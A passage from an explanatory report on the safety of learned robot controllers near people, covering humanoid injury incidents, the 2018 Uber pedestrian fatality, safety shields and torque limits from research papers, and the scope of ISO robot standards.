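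The museum's explanation, operator error, does not rule out either omission. The operator's mistake led to an injury because nothing between the remote control and the robot's leg checked whether a child was within reach. In Linyi, the staff had put up a safety line and repeatedly warned people to keep back. A rental company representative told reporters that the robot could not stop a movement in time once it had received the command. An attentive operator could not have made up for that limitation of the machine or its software.

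The Chengdu incident does not fit this pattern, because the robot left its planned path. It may have slipped and lost track of its position, received a wrong command, or had a fault. Without more information, assigning it to any of the four omissions would be guesswork.

The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes another case, from December 2025, in which a G1 kicked an engineer while copying someone's movements in real time. If the person being copied had kicked, the robot did what it was supposed to do. A policy probably turned the person's movements into joint commands here too, but the policy was not the source of the kick.

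### The Uber crash of 2018

The best-documented death in this area involved a different kind of failure that closely resembles these. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software did.

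| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
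| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted movement partly from the usual goal of each type of object. It assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

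When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software also waited one second before braking, while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour) just before it hit her.

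The car could have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted the woman's path when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres away. It would have stopped in about 42 metres if it had braked within the software's own limits, which allowed a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, reached gradually.

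Of the four omissions, the Uber case most closely matches simulated people who behave unlike real ones, because Uber's engineers had built in a wrong assumption about where people cross roads. But that assumption was in the rules the car used to predict movement while driving, not in a training simulator. The car's software detected, classified, predicted and planned in separate stages, rather than using an RL policy trained in simulation.

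The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the impact. The contributing factors the NTSB listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

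After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake as hard as allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. It also let Volvo's emergency braking operate while the car drove itself. Adding pedestrians to a training simulator would not have been the obvious way to fix these problems.

### The "fatal crashes" in a survey of simulator training

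Da and colleagues write in their survey that "fatal crashes happened in real-world executions" of self-driving cars, as an example of harm from the gap between simulators and the world. The reference they give does not support this.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. It lists 47 collisions and minor contacts, and the researchers would not expect any of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In three of them, a pedestrian or cyclist touched the side of a Waymo car that had already stopped.

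Of the 47 contacts, 20 actually happened. Waymo predicted the other 27 by simulating what the car would have done if the human operator had not taken over and, where necessary, how other people on the road would have responded. These predictions depend on a reactive human behaviour model that produces one fixed response to each situation. Real people vary, so the study includes some uncertainty about how people behave. It includes no fatal crash.

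People have died in crashes involving automated cars, as in Tempe. But neither the Tempe crash nor the Waymo data is a case of a policy trained in simulation causing such a death, so neither supports the survey's claim.

### Why nobody can count these failures yet

Calculating a useful failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of how much the robots were used. Schwall and colleagues provide both for contacts of any kind, or about one actual or predicted contact per 130,000 miles. No comparable data exist for humanoids in public places. 第一财经 cites a count of 153,000 Chinese companies with business related to robot rental in April 2026, but neither that count nor the size of the rental market shows how many hours robots spend near people.

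The number of failures is just as uncertain. The Xiangyang kick attracted wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after it happened, while the family was still arguing over compensation. If the parties had settled in the first week, the press might never have reported it. Videos of a humanoid kicking a child also spread much faster than reports of a delivery robot bruising someone's ankle, so the known cases probably over-represent dramatic ones.

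Incident databases collect such reports but do not investigate them. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Ürümqi kick lists the date, the people harmed and the companies allegedly involved. It lists both motion control and remote operation as implicated systems, so it is unclear whether a policy or a person produced the movement. The entry has no information on how the controller was trained.

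The database's totals are also hard to use because of how it groups events. An event with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known case counts as a "variant" and is filed under the first one. Several similar kicks by the same model of robot could therefore count as one incident. Counting press reports would be worse. The Ürümqi entry has five, while a 2016 case in which a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping centre has 27, a difference that reflects press attention more than danger.

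The OECD runs a monitor that relies partly on AI-generated summaries. Its entry on Xiangyang, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), is dated August 2026, so counting incidents by entry date would put the injury in the wrong year. The entry attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed the operator. It also classifies the system's task as reasoning and planning, which is a poor description of a martial arts routine. A researcher searching the database for failures of autonomous robots would find this case but could not tell from the entry that the robot's autonomy was in doubt.

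Companies hold the missing information, so better databases would not solve the problem. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by 第一财经, points out that police determine responsibility after a traffic accident, but there is often no trusted third party to do so when a robot injures someone. Insurers cannot supply the information either, because they have almost no history of claims for these robots and manufacturers may be unwilling to share their data.

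No public record confirms that a simulator-trained policy was in control during any of the eight humanoid incidents described here. The strongest evidence is Liv's statement about DeREK, which comes with an unverified video and does not mention simulation. Such policies could still have been in control in most of the eight, since simulator training is now a standard way to make humanoids balance and perform. To classify any of the incidents with confidence, an investigator would need the robot's logs, a list of what the controller could sense, and a description of the simulator and reward its engineers used.

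## Limits placed outside the learned controller

Engineers can stop a policy from hurting someone without knowing why it would have. They add a *shield*, a separate safety program that checks the policy's commands and overrides those that could lead to harm. If the delivery robot's policy commands full speed towards a person, the shield brakes, whether the policy did not account for the person, lost no reward in training for hitting people, or predicted that the person would step aside.

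The shield still needs data on where people are and how fast they can move, and the robot needs a safe way to stop. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff) describes a shield that meets these requirements for a robot arm bolted to a table.

### How the shield checks a movement

The policy controls an arm with six joints and issues a new target position five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second, so it makes about 50 checks for each of the policy's commands.

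1. When a new target arrives, a planner computes a smooth movement towards it.
2. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of that movement and adds a *failsafe trajectory*, which brakes the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through before stopping. It encloses each part of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.
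4. It calculates all the space the person could reach in the same time. It starts from the measured positions of the person's joints, adds the measurement error, and assumes that no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from the safety standard ISO 13855.
5. If none of the arm's capsules overlaps the person's, the arm makes the 4 milliseconds of intended movement. Otherwise it follows the failsafe trajectory that passed the previous check.

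The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it makes each movement only if the shield has already verified that it can stop safely from the end of that movement. It therefore always has a verified stop available. This holds without a model of human behaviour, because the shield accounts for every human movement up to the speed limit, however unlikely.

Hard braking keeps the shield from being too restrictive. A joint can accelerate or slow by at most 2 radians per second squared in ordinary movement, but by up to 10 on the failsafe trajectory. With the published settings, a joint at its top speed of 2 radians per second stops in about 0.23 seconds instead of 1.1. A person moving at 2 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in the shorter time and about 2.3 metres in the longer one.

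The guarantee covers only a moving arm. Someone can still walk into the arm after it has stopped, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

### How much room a stop needs

The same reasoning gives a minimum distance for the delivery robot. Suppose a person walks towards it at speed v_p while it drives towards them at speed v_r. The robot takes a time t_r to react and then brakes evenly for a time t_b. With a sensor error of e, the gap between them at the start has to exceed:

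S = v_p(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_b + e

The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The next two are the distances the robot travels while it reacts and while it brakes.

A robot driving at 1 metre per second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds travels 0.25 metres. In the same 0.4 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The gap between them must therefore exceed 0.89 metres plus the sensor error. The table shows how this minimum gap changes when only one condition changes at a time.

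| Condition | Person covers | Robot covers | Gap needed, before sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| Person moves at 2 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 1.05 m |
| Wet floor doubles the braking time | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 1.52 m |
| Robot drives at 2 m/s with the same brakes | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 1.92 m |

In every row, the person travels farther than the robot. Driving slowly helps mainly because the robot stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to get close.

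A shield can have its own reality gap. If its engineers measured the brakes on a dry floor, the shield will start braking at 0.89 metres on the wet floor, where it needs to start at 1.52 metres. This is an ordinary parameter mismatch, and the engineers can correct it by using the braking time from the most slippery floor they expect.

Someone who steps out of an office is harder to protect. If they appear half a metre in front of the robot, walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it can stop in time only if it was driving at about 0.5 metres per second or less. The shield would therefore have to slow the robot near every closed door in case someone was about to come out. Thumm and Althoff avoid this problem by assuming that the shield always has the person's position.

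These distances also make a shielded robot slow in tight spaces. At 2 metres per second, the delivery robot needs a gap of almost 2 metres. Many corridors don't have that much room, so it would have to slow down for nearly everyone it passed. In a crowd it could freeze, as robots with overcautious planners do.

### What the shield did to learning

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without, each for 6,000 attempts next to a simulated person. The person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. For each attempt, they shifted the person by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and delayed the start by up to a second.

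In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person was blocking.

| Random targets | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the moving arm hit the person | 0% | About 20% |
| Attempts that reached the target, at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |

The policy without the shield learned slightly faster. With the shield, about 10% of attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way. The shield therefore barely reduced the number of completed tasks, though the table does not show how much longer the successful attempts took.

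In the other experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target but never on the target itself. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. Without the shield, the arm hit the person in almost every attempt during the first half of training. By the end it still hit them in about a quarter of attempts, and it never learned to reach the target.

A collision ends the attempt, so the unshielded policy rarely experienced the area beyond the person. The shield paused the robot instead of letting it collide, and the policy could then try another direction. This suggests that safety limits don't always make learning harder.

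The reward may explain part of the difference. The arm lost 1 point at every step until it reached the target, so it could lose fewer points in a quick collision than on a long detour. But Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions, and the unshielded policy did no better.

Both experiments took place in simulation with a single recording. The guarantee still applies to any movement within the speed limit, but the detour may not work with other people because the policy may have learned one person's routine. A policy trained with a shield has also never learned from hitting anyone, so engineers can't safely remove the shield when training ends.

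### Putting people into manipulation training

Human-Robot Gym, a 2023 benchmark by Thumm and colleagues, includes the same shield in a simulator with people in it. It has seven robot arms and eight tasks, including reaching for a target beside a person, lifting an object together, hammering, stacking and handing things over.

The simulated people replay motion-capture recordings, 8 to 15 for each task. The software adds idle movements to fill the time when the robot is slower than the recording. In a handover, for example, the person shifts about until the robot has done its part, and then the recording continues. The person responds to the robot only at these points and would not pull back from an arm that came too close.

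A shield that stops the arm before any contact would make handovers impossible, so for those tasks the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch the person. Thumm and colleagues describe contact at this speed as painless. The slowdown prevents a hard knock, but the arm can still squeeze a hand against a table. The researchers plan to add a controller that also limits contact force.

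Thumm and colleagues trained policies on six of the eight tasks. The policies could solve the reaching and object-moving tasks, and the best method moved objects successfully in nearly 100% of attempts. Policies had partial success at lifting an object with a person and at handing an object to a person. No method could take an object from a person or stack objects with a person. Thumm and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complex handling and complex human movement. The shield can keep a policy from hitting moving people during training, but the policy still has to learn how to work with them.

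To check whether policies had memorised the recordings, the researchers also trained on seven of the nine recordings for the lifting task and tested on the other two. Performance was only slightly lower, which is encouraging, but all nine recordings show people doing the same task. They mention that a policy trained in the benchmark has run on a real robot in a human environment.

### Limiting damage while a policy adapts

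This kind of shield needs a precise model of how the robot stops. Held and colleagues take a less demanding approach for robots that keep learning after they leave the simulator. They let the policy make mistakes but limit how hard the robot's motors can push until the policy makes fewer mistakes.

The engineers first write a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. Let p be the share of time steps in which the robot breaks the rule, and let T be the limit on the turning force, or torque, of each joint. Held and colleagues assume that damage occurs only when the robot breaks the rule, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to T. In suitable units, the expected damage is then at most pT, and the method keeps this below a chosen budget D:

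pT ≤ D

The robot starts with a torque limit below D, so it stays within the budget even if it breaks the rule at every step. After each batch of attempts, the method measures p and estimates how much it could rise in the next batch. It adds two amounts:

- the share of commands that asked for at least as much torque as the old limit allowed, since a higher limit would change them
- the share of commands that could change because the policy itself has just changed

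The prediction assumes that every changed command breaks the rule. With the size of policy update the researchers allowed, the second amount is about 13 percentage points. If the robot broke the rule in 10% of steps and the first amount is 2 points, the predicted p is 10 + 2 + 13, or 25%. A budget of 0.5 then allows a torque limit of 0.5/0.25, or 2 newton metres. The limit can rise by at most 5% per batch, so reaching that value may take several batches.

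The researchers tested this on a PR2, a two-armed robot that had to swirl a cup without tipping it. In simulation, they made the arm's parts 10 to 100 times lighter than in training. With a fixed limit of 3 newton metres, the robot went far over the damage budget at first, while the adaptive limit kept it within budget. When they left out either of the two predictions, the robot exceeded the budget. Even with the full method, the robot exceeded the budget in some trials that used other budgets, which the researchers attributed to small batches.

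On the real PR2, the method stayed within the budget in all three runs. In a separate test, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds from a cup in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 for a robot without torque limits.

The real arm had so much friction that the researchers had to start with a limit of 1.8 newton metres, although the budget was 1.3. If the robot had broken the rule at every step, it would have exceeded the budget in the first batch, so the starting guarantee did not apply. The runs succeeded because the policy was already fairly good.

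None of the tests involved people. A delivery robot that can't detect people will never record that it came too close to one, so its measured p will be low and the method will let it push harder. Because the budget limits average damage, it may also permit a serious injury if such injuries are rare enough.

The 2026 paper *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* tries to prove bounds on harm for as long as a policy is in use, but its method needs extra data if the simulator underestimates harm, as a simulator without people does. That data would have to come from encounters with people, the same encounters the engineers wanted to make safe. A torque limit or a shield could make them less dangerous, but the proof would then apply to the robot with that safeguard in place.

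### What the shield has to know about people

A shield can't protect someone it has not detected. Thumm and Althoff assume that the shield can locate all of a person's joints within a known error, for example with a motion-capture system. They say it could also use light curtains, beams that register when someone crosses them, but the arm would then have to move more cautiously. In a public corridor, if the shield and the policy use the same scanner, neither can detect the person lying below the delivery robot's scanner.

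A shield may need to distinguish people from objects as well as detect that something is there. A robot developer interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* explains that a humanoid coming down an aisle must first recognise a human, "not a stone pillar". In the stopping example, a shield that misclassified the walking person as a pillar would account for the robot's 0.25 metres of movement but not the person's 0.64. The shield could instead treat every unidentified object as a person, but the robot would then stop for pillars too.

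The shield is also designed for a maximum human speed, which someone running for a lift will exceed. Suppose it allows for speeds up to 2 metres per second and brakes at a gap of 1.05 metres, but the person is running at 3 metres per second. They reach the robot while it is still moving at about 0.4 metres per second. The guarantee has failed, but the robot is moving less than half as fast as it would have been without the shield.

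Assuming that people can move faster would restore the guarantee but require a larger gap. With a limit of 3 metres per second, the gap in the example grows to 1.45 metres. Engineers must therefore choose how unusual a person the robot should be prepared for, much as they do when they add inattentive people to a simulator. The shield's assumption is easier to check because it is a single number, whereas what a policy has learned about people is spread across a neural network.

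### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An arm bolted to a table is safe once it stops moving, but cutting power to a humanoid makes it fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Limiting the humanoid's torque, as Held and colleagues do with an arm, could also make its legs give way.

Agility Robotics has addressed part of this problem in Digit, a humanoid that moves containers in warehouses and factories. When someone presses its emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Engineers call this a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the power goes off once the robot stops, and that a separate safety computer meets performance level d, a reliability grade for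 safety controls.

An emergency button works only if someone notices the danger in time. One Digit robot carrying baskets in a car-parts factory had no equipment for detecting people, so it worked behind a plexiglass barrier. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can detect people itself. The company says it responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

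A kneeling robot probably needs little or no active balancing, and if it topples, it falls a shorter distance. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, said the robot's response depends on what kind of human presence it detects (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*).

Kneeling also takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, and someone coming round a corner may already be closer than that. The video shows a single staged encounter, so it can't establish how often the robot would kneel too late.

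Digit also combines a learned controller with outside limits. Agility used NVIDIA's simulators to develop the robot's whole-body control, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. Agility attributes Digit 5's detection of people to "proprietary AI algorithms", so the safety system may also depend on a learned network. That network could have its own blind spots, and a reliability grade for the safety computer does not measure how often the cameras miss a person.

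Robots cannot stop some movements quickly. A humanoid halfway through a spinning kick is on one leg and has to put the other down before it can stand still. A shield for such a robot would have to check the whole kick before it began. If the kick took 1.5 seconds and the robot's leg reached 80 centimetres, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would have to be at least 3.2 metres away when it started. At the public shows where humanoids kicked children, a check like this could have blocked the command if the robot could detect the children.

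For less regular movements, engineers would need to know at every moment whether a stop would succeed. The monitor that Sun and colleagues built for the G1 estimates this, but an estimate that is usually right can't replace a verified stop, which the Munich shield must always have for its guarantee to hold.

### What the safety standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international safety standards for industrial robots. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The table gives the status of the three standards most relevant here.

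| Standard | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Revised editions published in February 2025 | Industrial robots, and the workplaces where companies install them |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Published in 2016; marked for revision in June 2025 | People and industrial robots sharing a workspace |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, under consultation in June 2026 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance |

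Part 1 of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot itself, including its stopping functions, its speed limits and how its stopping time and distance are measured. The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes for safety functions, adds a maximum-force test for one class, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

Part 1 has sections on both methods used in Human-Robot Gym, which it calls *speed and separation monitoring* (keeping enough distance to stop) and *power and force limiting* (permitting contact within limits). The Munich researchers based their shield on a 2021 draft of Part 1, so their statements about compliance refer to that draft. Like a shield, the standard deals with what the machine does, and none of the section headings in the final version concerns how a controller was trained.

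The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot". It treats only a whole application as collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife. Part 2 therefore contains most of the requirements that used to be in ISO/TS 15066.

ISO still publishes ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) as a separate document. Its replacement is at an early stage, and the first part will cover "biomechanical thresholds and data", according to the project entry for ISO's *Collaborative Safety*. These thresholds describe how much contact a human body can tolerate. Better data, such as the measurements by Behrens and colleagues, could help both simulator designers and safety engineers.

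Neither ISO 10218 nor the standard for driverless industrial trucks deals with robots that fall over when they lose power. The proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around and that the truck standard excludes balancing robots. Agility was among those who pushed for a new standard, according to Automation World.

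The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into workplaces.

The draft does not cover a humanoid performing in a shopping centre, because of where it works and often also because someone is steering it. Nor does it cover the delivery robot if that robot works in a building open to the public. ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for non-industrial settings. ISO 10218 likewise assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, and ISO (2025) excludes from Part 2 any situation in which the public has access.

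In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adoption of key safety standards in research lagged behind the technology.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on nine planned mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, 新华网 reports. A planned standard on ethical design would require a robot to get the user's consent before intimate physical contact. The standard is a response to the spread of humanoids into homes, childcare and public services, where ISO's industrial standards do not apply. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns the plans for these standards, so manufacturers do not yet have new force limits or stopping distances to meet.
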